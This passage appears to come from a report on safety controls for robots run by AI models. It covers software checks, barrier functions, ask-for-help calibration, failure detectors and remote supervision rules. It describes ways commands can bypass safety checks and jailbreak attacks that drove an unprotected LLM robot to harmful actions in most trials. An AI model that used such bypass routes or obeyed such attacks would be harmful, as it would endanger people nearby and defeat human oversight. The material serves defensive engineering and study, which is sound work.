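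The proof depends almost entirely on the premise that every movement command passes through the check, which is difficult to guarantee on a real robot. In ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, any program on the robot's network can by default publish movement commands. A technician's laptop or a forgotten demonstration script could drive the wheels without the check, and one such route makes the proof inapplicable. Qin and colleagues examined 240,000 decision logs from their simulations and found no command that had bypassed their check, but this confirms only that the simulator had the structure they gave it. The proof also doesn't establish that the rules are right.

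Fallback routines are a likely way for commands to bypass the software checks. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) discuss software agents that operate a screen by mouse and keyboard when a structured interface is inadequate. They warn that this fallback becomes a way around the controls unless the same rules apply to both methods. The same problem arises if a recovery routine backs a robot away from an obstacle without checking what is behind the robot.

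The safety controller is deliberately independent of the software check, because its stops must work even if the check crashes. Qin and colleagues' system halts all actions if its check fails. Halting suits a wheeled robot in an open corridor but could make a humanoid fall.

### What the simulated trials measured

Qin and colleagues tested their design in 1,000 randomised simulator trials with a robot arm on a mobile base. In half of the trials, the model attempted something it had no authority to do, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the rest, something went wrong during an action that the software had allowed, such as the arm pressing too hard or a person coming too close.

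The software intercepted 96.2% of the unauthorised actions and blocked no legitimate ones. It detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution. Unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without any check. In a separate experiment with failures such as a missed grasp or a blocked path, the robot recovered in 90.7% of cases, compared with 33.4% without the system.

The researchers also removed components one at a time. Without the admission step, interception fell from 97.2% to 50.9%, and without the watcher, detection during execution fell to zero. Removing the recovery manager cut successful recoveries from 93.0% to 31.1%.

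The 61.3% detection rate is very weak evidence of how often real sensors would notice a violation. When a violation occurred, the program decided at random whether the simulated watcher noticed it, so the watcher did not have to recognise a person in a camera image. The researchers had set the probability of detection at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for four equally common types of environment. These average 0.60, so the result largely reflects an input. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this connection and attribute the small excess to violations that lasted long enough for a second chance of detection.

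The figure for unsafe continuation has a different problem, which showed up when the researchers varied the watcher's sensitivity in another experiment. The last column below is 100% minus the other two results.

| Sensitivity set by the researchers | Violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0% | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.4 | 31.8% | 47.8% | 20.4% |
| 0.6 | 46.9% | 32.7% | 20.4% |
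| 0.8 | 77.8% | 18.6% | 3.6% |
| 1.0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 3.6% |

A violation that the watcher misses should normally count as an unsafe continuation, but when the watcher detects nothing, a fifth of violations are missing from that count. This missing share falls by 16.8 percentage points as the watcher's sensitivity rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Incidents in which people come too close make up 16.7% of violations, and the watcher ignores them unless its sensitivity exceeds 0.7. The evaluation probably did not count these incidents as unsafe when the watcher was set to ignore them.

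In the main experiment, where three of the four environments did not account for people, the remainder is 16.5%. Counting it as unsafe would raise the result from 22.2% to 38.7%. That would still be a large improvement on 100%, but the unsafe figure for the systems without a watcher excluded no such remainder.

The same setting explains the lowest result in the study, a detection rate of 24.8% for people who came too close. The software checked for people only in the environment designed for spaces shared with them, which accounted for about a quarter of the trials. The figure therefore does not predict the detection rate in a hospital that has chosen the right settings, although a hospital that chose the wrong ones could switch off the detection of people without realising it.

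The recovery results also depend on the simulation's assumed success rate of 88% to 92% per attempt for reversible actions. The more dependable finding is that software which stops checking when movement begins can't respond to anything that goes wrong afterwards.

### Fallback controllers, written rules and formal plans

The Simplex architecture switches to a verified fallback controller while that controller can still make the robot safe, without evaluating the model's plans. For the hospital robot, the fallback could be braking. The robot needs 0.3 m to stop from 1.0 m/s, so the switch has to happen while more than 0.3 m is clear ahead, with extra room if a person is approaching.

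Simplex works however strangely the model behaves, because the switch depends only on the robot's physical condition. But engineers need a fallback that is safe wherever the switch might occur, which is fairly easy for a wheeled base and much harder for a walking robot or an arm handing someone a hot drink. Simplex also cannot detect that a robot moving safely is carrying the wrong medicine. Qin and colleagues say it provides monitoring and recovery, but not control over which capabilities a robot may use.

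Written rules can help screen the tasks a model proposes for a robot. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a "robot constitution" that discouraged tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment. The model proposed tasks from a description of the camera image. In a second pass, it had to match each proposal to a suitable control method or give a reason for rejecting it. Over seven months, 53 robots in four office buildings made about 77,000 attempts at tasks, with one person typically supervising three to five robots.

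That early, large-scale demonstration provides little evidence about learned movement, because a scripted program carried out more than 73,000 of the attempts and the learned model RT-2 only 936. Ahn and colleagues also stated that even correctly prompted models offer no guarantee of safety, and they added conventional controls.

People who write such rules by hand will overlook hazards. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses models to generate rules from images of dangerous scenes and hospital injury reports. With the best generated rules, a model's judgements of what was undesirable agreed with people's in 84.3% of cases. The disagreements can include needless refusals as well as missed dangers, but roughly one case in six is still too many for a hospital to rely on such rules alone. The figure also measures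 judgements about described situations, not the behaviour of a moving robot.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that uses a language model to interpret safety rules and a conventional program to enforce them. The rules start out general, such as not harming anyone. A language model that the user can't prompt reads a map of the robot's surroundings and translates the rules into temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. If the map shows a visitor in corridor 3, "do not harm people" might become "never go to corridor 3".

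The conventional program then steps through the robot's plan and tests it against these statements. The robot carries out the plan if it satisfies them; otherwise, the program substitutes behaviour that does. This check guarantees that the robot complies with the rules as translated, but not that the language model translated them correctly.

RoboGuard gives users no access to the interpreting model because carefully worded instructions can defeat a language model's own refusals. In simulation, such attacks succeeded in 92.3% of attempts against the unprotected robot and 2.3% with RoboGuard. When attackers could see the system's internal state, the rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2%. RoboGuard didn't block any of the harmless tasks. Both the planner and the interpreter ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, so the exact percentages may differ on current systems.

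The researchers repeated the test on a physical Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. All the attacks succeeded without RoboGuard, and none of 35 succeeded with it. With a sample that small, the true success rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. The physical test supports the simulated result but can't show that RoboGuard works better on a real robot than in simulation.

Qin and colleagues compared their system with their own imitation of RoboGuard, which detected no violations during execution. The comparison is slightly unfair to the original, which kept reviewing plans as the map changed. In one physical test, someone told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore at first because the map showed nobody, but blocked the approach once a person appeared on the map. It did not monitor the force or speed of the robot's movements.

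### Limiting each movement

The hospital robot's vision-language-action model may never name a capability or write out a plan. Qin and colleagues concede that their design may not fit such models without changes to the architecture. For these models, the software has to check the robot's movements instead, for example with control barrier functions.

Let h be a safety margin that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The robot may only make movements that satisfy

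dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. When the margin is large, it may shrink quickly. When it is small, it may shrink only slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A robot that starts with a positive margin and always satisfies the inequality never crosses the limit.

*LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action models, defines the margin by the distance to the nearest obstacle and a fixed threshold. Suppose the hospital robot drives straight towards a visitor who is standing still at distance d, and must stay at least 0.5 m away. Then h = d − 0.5. At speed v the distance shrinks by v metres per second, so dh/dt = −v and the inequality becomes

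v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

With α set at 1 per second, the limit is 1.5 m/s when the visitor is 2.0 m away, so the software leaves the model's command of 1.0 m/s unchanged. At 1.0 m, it cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s. At 0.6 m the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at 0.5 m the robot must stand still. The software chooses the permitted command closest to the one the model proposed.

If the visitor walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the limit falls by 1.6 m/s. At 2.0 m it is −0.1 m/s, so the robot must back away. At 1.0 m the robot would have to reverse at 1.1 m/s. If its top speed is 1.0 m/s, no available command satisfies the inequality, and the guarantee no longer holds.

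*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. Laser scanners and depth cameras map the occupied space. From this map, the software calculates a margin that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. It then applies the inequality to points all over the arm and to any object the arm is holding.

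The model proposes a short sequence of movements ten times a second, but the filter corrects commands 150 times a second, so it can react when someone reaches into the workspace partway through a sequence. The filter in *LIBERO-Safety* instead corrects each sequence as a whole when the model issues it, so it can't react to such a change until the next sequence.

In 1,600 simulated attempts, the share without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%. Task success also rose, from 49.1% to 55.5%, partly because fewer attempts ended in a collision. But success fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in tasks where the object to be moved varied. Some attempts failed because the model kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

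Wilkinson and colleagues then ran the system on a physical arm, which placed a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The margin stayed positive throughout. This is good evidence that the method can run fast enough with real sensors, but a failure rate can't be estimated from a single continuous trial. The sensors also only had to cover a cube 1.5 m on each side, while a delivery robot has to see an entire corridor with sensors on its own body.

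In the physical test, the software erases the object to be grasped and its destination from the map, because the arm could not otherwise touch them. It might also erase a hand reaching for the same object, so this step would need attention before people worked beside such an arm.

Research on these filters is moving quickly, though mostly in simulation. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that its filter led to fewer collisions and more completed tasks than an earlier one, AEGIS, on the simulated benchmark Wilkinson and colleagues used.

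### Unnamed hazards, unseen people and irreversible actions

A barrier function based on distance would let a robot place a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, because neither action involves a collision. Sermanet and colleagues include both in their list of hazards. Researchers have begun to use barrier functions to enforce constraints based on what objects are, as in the work by Brunke and colleagues cited in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026). But a person or model still has to identify the hazard first. Ravichandran and colleagues found that RoboGuard could fail when it had to recognise a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool.

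A hospital could reverse the default and have the software refuse any action that no rule expressly permits. That would catch more unforeseen hazards, but staff would face constant requests for approval and might soon grant them without looking. The default probably has to vary by task, and be stricter for handling medicine than for driving an empty robot back to its charger.

Better rules don't protect a person the sensors miss. RoboGuard makes no rule to protect someone who isn't on its map, and a barrier function measures the distance only to obstacles the sensors have detected. If a linen cart hides the visitor, both checks may approve full speed. The risk is greater when a check uses the same camera images as the model, because both can then make the same mistake. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that an AI agent reviewing another agent's work is not an external verifier if it sees the same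 misleading context.

Rollback is also of limited use for robots. A computer can often restore a saved file, but Zhu and Cai point out that physical actions have no general equivalent. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in only 53.3% of cases, partly because some capabilities had no reversible state. Their example of rollback for a grasping capability is to release the object and retract the arm, which would break a glass sample tube held a metre above the floor. A robot that reverses along its route may hit someone who has stepped behind it. Each rollback is a new movement, so it needs to go through the same check as any other.

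Before a robot does something that can't be undone, such as giving a patient medicine, the software should ask a person for approval. Zhu and Cai argue that asking afterwards only notifies people and gives them no control. Manifests can mark some of these actions in advance. But "drive to the laboratory" would normally count as reversible, because the robot can drive back, and it becomes irreversible only if the robot injures a visitor.

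## How a robot decides to ask a person

Runtime software can pass a decision to a person, but it needs a rule for when to do so. A robot has reason to ask when it is uncertain which action is right, as when a nurse tells it to take "the box" and there are two boxes on the desk. It also has reason to ask when an action is risky or impossible to undo, such as giving a patient a medicine, even if the model assigns a very high probability to its choice.

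### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

| | Mistake is easy to correct | Mistake is dangerous or permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Model is confident | Act: return to the usual charger | Ask: give a patient a medicine |
| Model is uncertain | Act or ask, whichever costs less: choose a shelf for clean linen | Ask and wait: choose between two patients with the same surname |

A confidence threshold separates the two rows but ignores the columns, so it treats the medicine like the charger. Suppose that asking costs c, a wrong action costs L, and the robot's choice is right with probability p. If the person always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the cost of the question:

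(1 − p)L > c, or p < 1 − c/L

If a question takes one minute of a nurse's time and linen on the wrong shelf takes five minutes to move, the robot should ask only when its probability of being right is below 80%. If the hospital considers a wrong medicine as bad as 10,000 lost minutes, the robot should ask whenever that probability is below 99.99%. With a single threshold of 95%, the robot would ask needless questions about linen and would hand over medicine without asking when its probability of being right was only 99%.

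The formula also works only if p is accurate, and language models can assign high confidence to wrong answers. Showing that a robot picks the wrong medicine less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 attempts without an error. For such actions, always requiring a person's approval is more sensible than using any confidence threshold.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that involves both ambiguity and danger. Someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction is ambiguous, so the robot should ask which bowl the person means. If the metal bowl were the only one there, the instruction would be clear, but the robot could still start a fire by following it.

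### Conformal prediction

A robot can ask a person when its model is uncertain, but engineers need to know how low the model's probability has to be before the robot asks. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from examples with known answers. Ren and colleagues applied it to robot planning in a system called KnowNo.

KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each letter. Comparing letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

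Before the robot starts work, engineers collect N scenes and mark the correct option in each. The score of a scene is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly. The engineers choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this score is q, the robot keeps every option y whose probability f(y) is high enough:

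C = {y : f(y) ≥ 1 − q}

If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 400 scenes and an error rate of 15%, k is 341. Suppose the 341st score is 0.78. The threshold is then 0.22, and the hospital robot's two-box problem might look like this:

| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A: take the blue box to the laboratory | 0.46 | Yes |
| B: take the white box to the laboratory | 0.31 | Yes |
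| C: take both boxes | 0.12 | No |
| D: wait at the desk | 0.04 | No |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.07 | No |

The robot asks whether the nurse means the blue box or the white one. If the hospital accepted only 5% errors, k would rise to 381. If the 381st score were 0.90, the threshold would fall to 0.10 and option C would stay on the list too. A lower accepted error rate therefore produces longer lists and more questions.

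The method works because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all N + 1 scores. The chance that it is no higher than the k-th calibration score is therefore at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. Whenever the score is that low, the correct option is on the list. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although a poor model leaves more options on the list, so the robot asks a person more often.

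This guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital would have only one. Ren and colleagues therefore made the threshold slightly stricter, so that the target success rate would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

A task with several steps needs a further adjustment, because errors accumulate. If ten independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on complete tasks, scoring each one by the step where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability.

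### What KnowNo achieved

In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with an arm had to put objects away, throw them out or heat them. Using KnowNo, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67%. It completed the task in 76% of trials because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. With a simpler method, it chose the right plan equally often but asked for help in 81% of trials. When it never asked for help, it chose the right plan in only 62%.

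In a second experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, which it knew only in part. It completed 74% of 50 trials, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% without help. But it asked at least once in 92% of trials, so it would save staff on a busy ward little attention. These experiments used a Google language model from 2023, and with a better planner the robot should need to ask fewer questions.

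The guarantee is also limited because it covers all scenes together, including those in which a person chose the answer. If the robot asks in 67% of scenes, it acts alone in 33%. The guarantee permits errors in 15% of all scenes, and these could all occur when the robot acts alone, so about 45% of its unassisted choices could be wrong. A hospital should therefore measure separately how often the robot errs when it doesn't ask.

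### Why shared spaces break the guarantee

The guarantee depends on new scenes resembling the calibration scenes. Suppose a hospital calibrates its robot on scenes that are 90% quiet and 10% crowded. The correct option is missing from the robot's list in 5% of the quiet scenes and 50% of the crowded ones, so the overall error rate is 9.5%, within a 10% target. During visiting hours, crowded scenes make up 40% of the total, and the same robot's error rate rises to 23%.

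An average can also hide a dangerous group of scenes. In the example, the hospital met its target overall, but the robot's list lacked the correct option in half of all crowded scenes.

Hospitals and other shared spaces change in ways that factories can often prevent. Wards move, new equipment arrives, and visitors who have learned that the robot stops for people may begin to step in front of it. Recalibrating the robot with new examples helps and can be fairly quick. Ren and colleagues took 1.5 hours to label the examples for single-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step tasks. But these examples only cover conditions that the hospital has already recorded.

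Two other assumptions are just as important in a corridor. The first is that the text given to the planner mentions every relevant object. If the camera misses a visitor, the visitor's presence can't make the planner less certain. The second is that the person who answers chooses correctly.

### Predicting failure during a movement

KnowNo chooses between steps that a planner has written out. A vision-language-action model may produce only movements, and a movement can go wrong even when the instruction was clear. Researchers have therefore built detectors that estimate, during execution, whether an attempt will fail.

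*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads the internal values a vision-language-action model computes just before it produces an action. A small neural network, trained on successful and failed attempts, turns these values into a failure score in less than a millisecond. When the score crosses a threshold, the robot can stop or a person can take over.

The researchers tested it on a Franka robot arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a knife on a plate and unfolding a cloth. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and left three tasks out of training. On familiar tasks, a failed attempt received a higher score than a successful one in about 87% of comparisons. On new tasks this fell to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. In simulation, the average for new tasks was 78%.

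A detector that scores 64% on new tasks is too weak to decide alone when a hospital robot needs help. *SAFE* also used conformal prediction to limit false alarms, but on new tasks the false alarm rate exceeded the limit on three of five benchmarks, including the physical arm. This is direct evidence that the guarantee weakens when new scenes differ from the calibration scenes.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, a detector called FIPER that needs no examples of failure. FIPER combines two signals. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are to the policy. The second measures how scattered the movements are when the policy generates many possible movements from the same image. Two clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, are acceptable, but movements spread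 over many directions suggest that the policy has no clear plan.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals stay high over a short period, because a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two physical ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. Each physical task had only 20 test runs.

The table applies their average results to a hypothetical hospital robot that attempts 200 tasks a day and fails at ten.

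| Alarm rule | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 76 | 12% |
| Both signals, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 38 | 19% |
| Either signal, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 190 | 5% |

With the first rule, staff would get about seven false alarms for every correct one. The ratio might be better in practice, because many of the test runs used deliberately altered objects or starting positions, which make false alarms more likely. Even so, the 91% detection rate makes the rule sound much more useful than it would be on a ward. The mathematical limit on false alarms applies to the stricter threshold in the table, not to the sensitive one that detects 91%.

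Both studies report the time of an alarm relative to the length of the attempt, not in seconds. FIPER's correct alarms came on average 30% of the way through the maximum time with the sensitive threshold, and 47% with the stricter one. In a task with a 60-second limit, 30% would mean an alarm after 18 seconds. The robot might already have dropped the object by then, so the remaining 42 seconds can't be counted as warning time.

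*SAFE* compares its detector's alarms with the moments when a person watching the recordings would have intervened, and many of the alarms came earlier. In one simulated benchmark, the detector flagged 40% of failures after a single time step. An alarm that early probably reflects a difficult task or starting position more than an error that has begun to develop.

FIPER has not yet been shown to work on vision-language-action models. Römer and colleagues tested it on policies trained for one task each and generated 30 to 256 movement sequences at every decision. In *SAFE*'s tests, generating just ten sequences instead of one made two large models about 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. The extra delay could matter more for a robot moving among people than for an arm folding rope.

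For both detectors, failure also means not completing the task, so a robot that bumps a visitor but delivers its samples on time counts as a success. Engineers who want warnings of harm would have to label contact and near misses as failures too, and collecting such examples with real people would be dangerous.

### What a request should contain

When the robot asks, the person needs enough information to decide. "Approve?" is a poor request because it hides the alternatives. For the two boxes, the nurse should see the proposed action, the other options, a current camera image and the reason for the request. Before an irreversible action, the robot should also tell the person what it won't be able to undo.

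The image is important because the model may have misread the scene. If it has mistaken a medicine box for a sample box, its written question will repeat the mistake, but a nurse who sees the picture may notice it. The nurse also needs a way to reject every option. In KnowNo, if none of the listed actions is right, the person supplies the right one if "an option not listed here" is still on the list, and otherwise stops the robot.

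An answer can go out of date quickly. A visitor walking at 1.6 m/s covers 16 m in the ten seconds a nurse might take to reply, so a corridor that was empty in the picture may no longer be empty. Her approval should therefore cover a specific action under stated conditions, and the runtime checks should test those conditions again before the robot moves.

### Waiting for an answer

A robot should normally stop before it asks a person what to do, because if it kept driving at 1.0 m/s while the person took 20 seconds to answer, it would travel 20 m. Stopping first also means the robot needs much less warning. The hospital robot takes 0.5 seconds to react and brake, so an alarm could be useful even if it came only a second before the harm. Without a stop, the alarm would have to come early enough for a person to read the request, understand it and reply.

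Stopping first works only if the robot can wait safely. An arm holding a glass tube should set it down if it can do so safely, and a robot in a doorway should move out of it before stopping, as it would after losing its signal. The safety controller must stay active while the robot waits, because people will walk around a robot that looks idle.

If no one answers, the robot should not treat silence as consent to a risky action. It can ask a second person and, if that person doesn't answer either, abandon the task and tell someone. If the choice is easy to correct, such as which of two unoccupied chargers to use, the robot can pick one itself.

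Waiting can also cause harm. Suppose a blood sample must reach the laboratory within 30 minutes, and a porter would need ten minutes to collect and deliver it. The robot has at most 20 minutes to get an answer and start moving, or less if its own journey takes more than ten minutes. If it can't start by then, it has to hand the job back while the porter can still deliver the sample on time. The time limit should therefore depend on the task, and the hospital has to make sure that someone will receive the message handing the job back. How long each robot waits also depends on how many robots one person is responsible for answering.

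### Relaxing approval as the robot proves reliable

To limit delays and careless approvals, researchers and AI developers have proposed that AI agents need approval often at first and less often as they prove reliable. For example, a hospital could require a nurse to approve every robot delivery in the first month, then only deliveries to unfamiliar wards.

This is reasonable for ordinary, reversible tasks, but a good record in ordinary scenes provides little evidence about rare ones. Suppose a person is lying on the floor during one trip in 10,000, and the robot would fail to recognise them every time. The chance of 3,000 trips without such an encounter is about 74%, so the robot would probably be given its greater freedom before anyone had seen the fault. Zhu and Cai similarly warn that one completed run can show that a task is feasible while revealing little about rare, severe failures.

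The record may also make the robot look safer than it is. If a supervisor corrected 40 bad proposals in a month before the robot acted, a log of accidents would include none of them. It would also omit bad proposals that a tired supervisor approved but that happened to do no harm. The hospital should count corrections and near misses, and have someone re-examine a sample of approved requests.

Zhu and Cai propose "justified delegation", in which an agent is permitted more actions only where evidence supports its limits on authority, failure detection, safe recovery and human control. For the hospital robot, this would mean staging the rare cases, for instance with a dummy on the corridor floor, before relaxing approval requirements for that corridor. Passing those tests would not justify letting the robot hand out medicine. After a model update, the hospital would have to restore the earlier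 approval requirements until the robot had again passed at least the tests that the update could affect.

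## Remote supervision and takeover

A hospital robot's supervisor sees the corridor only through the robot's cameras and may be responsible for robots in other buildings at the same time. How much she can help depends on which commands the robot accepts, how fast images and commands travel, and how many other robots need her attention at that moment.

### Monitoring, advice and driving

In remote monitoring, the robot works by itself and reports its position, battery level and faults. The supervisor can usually stop it but doesn't direct its work. In remote advice, she answers a question or suggests a route, but the robot still drives itself. In direct remote driving, the motors follow her commands instead of the model's.

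| | What travels over the link | Delay it tolerates | Who chooses the next movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Status messages and alerts, sometimes video; a stop command in return | Seconds, if the robot stops for people by itself | The robot |
| Advice | Images and a question; an answer or a suggested path in return | Seconds or even minutes, if the robot can wait safely | The robot, using the answer |
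| Driving | Continuous video; steering and speed commands many times a second in return | A few tenths of a second, less at high speed | The person |

Delay matters most in remote driving because the driver reacts to an old image and her command then takes time to reach the robot. Suppose the image and the command each take 150 milliseconds to arrive. At 1.0 m/s, the hospital robot moves 0.3 m before even an instant reaction could take effect. If the visitor is walking towards it, the gap between them shrinks by 0.8 m in that time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published on 31 March 2026, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says nobody has established a corresponding limit for remote advice.

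The senator's office questioned seven US companies that run driverless cars or trucks. Five reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. All seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

Most of these companies say their remote staff only advise the vehicles. Interiano (2026) states in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote staff can't drive Aurora's trucks, and that the trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) likewise says that its staff respond to individual requests from its driverless taxis and don't continuously watch any of them.

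Tesla is an exception because its staff may drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph (4.5 m/s), according to its letter to the senator. The car must start from a standstill, and the system first checks the connection and the car's condition. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 m during a 300-millisecond delay, so Tesla's missing delay figures would matter most. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

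*Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are safe together. Remote advice does differ technically from remote driving, because an adviser can't cause a crash by braking half a second late, but bad advice can still lead to a dangerous movement. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked remote staff whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

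The companies say their vehicles reject unsafe advice. A car can reject a path that runs through a cyclist it has detected, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a query it sent because its own assessment was uncertain. The senator's report raises the possibility that the agent had outdated images or no US driving licence. The agent worked in Michigan, so the overseas staffing that the report criticises can't explain this case. A misjudgement seems more likely.

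### A takeover step by step

Suppose the hospital robot has caught its arm on a bed rail, and the model has failed twice to free it. The robot stops and sends an alert with its location, the fault and the urgency. Software assigns the alert to a supervisor with the right training.

Before using the controls, the supervisor needs to see live camera views, the scanner's map, the position of the arm and whatever the gripper is holding. She also needs a recording of the last few seconds, because the cause of the problem may have moved out of view. The display should show the age of each image, since a frozen picture of an empty corridor looks just like a live one.

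The robot stays still until the supervisor explicitly accepts control. Opening the alert shouldn't count as acceptance, because a nurse might then believe that the supervisor had control while the supervisor was still reading the alert. Once she accepts, the robot must ignore movement commands from the model and from any other remote control, or two controllers could pull the arm in opposite directions.

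While the remote operator drives the robot, her commands should go through the same runtime checks as the model's. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even when someone orders an action through remote supervision. The checks are needed because she may see less than a person in the corridor would. The cameras may miss a child behind the robot, and she can't feel how hard the arm is pulling on the bed.

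Sometimes a remote operator's most useful action is to call someone on site. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a pupil in Santa Monica, a remote agent phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

After a takeover, the model's old plan may be out of date, for example because the gripper no longer holds a box or the robot no longer faces the ward desk. Before control returns to the model, the robot should therefore stand still, take new sensor readings and make a new plan, which must pass the runtime checks. The supervisor then confirms the return and watches the first movement in case the model repeats its mistake.

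### When the link drops

If the link fails while the supervisor is driving, the robot must not keep repeating her last command. Each command should therefore expire quickly, like the signal from a wireless stop, so the robot stops if no new command arrives. If commands expire after 0.25 seconds and the robot moves at 0.3 m/s, it travels 7.5 cm before it starts braking and about 2 cm while it brakes. At 1.0 m/s, it would travel 45 cm in total. May Mobility's letter to the senator describes a similar control that blocks expired commands.

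If the link drops while a supervisor is controlling the robot, control shouldn't revert automatically to the model. The supervisor took over because the model couldn't handle the situation, and with the link down nobody is watching it. The robot should stay in a safe state and alert staff on site, who need a way to free it by hand. When the link returns, the supervisor has to look at the scene and accept control again. A humanoid would also need on-board software that could make it set down its load and kneel without the supervisor.

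A lost link is simpler to handle while the robot is waiting for advice, because the robot can treat the loss as an unanswered question and hand the job back.

A road vehicle can't always stop where it is. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Aurora's trucks respond to an unanswered request for guidance with a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that this assumes a vehicle can pull over without the guidance it requested. The objection is serious if the vehicle requested help because it couldn't interpret the road, but weak if the request was to check whether the cabin was clean, which Waymo's remote staff also do.

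### The European rule on supervision

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function "where relevant". The function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. It may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and warn of danger that requires intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

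These limits seem to rule out a full takeover through the supervisory function. But the Regulation also recognises a "driver" who guides a machine by remote control, so a manufacturer could probably offer remote driving as another mode, subject to the rules for remote-controlled machinery. Advice is harder to classify, because telling the robot which of two boxes to take doesn't stop it, start it or move it to safety. The supervision firm might have to pass that question to a nurse.

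Some of the wording works badly if taken literally. If the camera fails, the supervisor can no longer see the robot, so the function should not allow her to stop it. A sensible manufacturer would make the robot stop by itself in that case. The ban on operating without the function also conflicts with letting a robot roll out of a fire doorway after it loses its signal. The manufacturer would have to argue that this short movement is part of stopping safely.

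The rule sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor. The Regulation defines the supervisory function as "non permanent" surveillance, so "active" probably means that the connection works and someone can receive alerts, not that someone is watching a screen. Section 3.2.4 also sets no time limit for responding, so a firm might formally comply with one supervisor for 100 robots even if she could not answer most alerts promptly.

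The rule fits homes less well. A family may not want anyone outside to be able to look in whenever the robot works, yet a home robot with a supervisory function can't operate without that function. The resident could perhaps act as supervisor by phone, since the definition only requires a person responsible for supervision. The Regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directives, so section 3.2.4 would not apply to a home humanoid if authorities treated it as a household appliance.

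### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has a more developed model for driverless road vehicles. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has allowed them in approved operating areas if a natural person acts as technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*). The supervisor doesn't have to watch each vehicle continuously but must respond when it contacts them.

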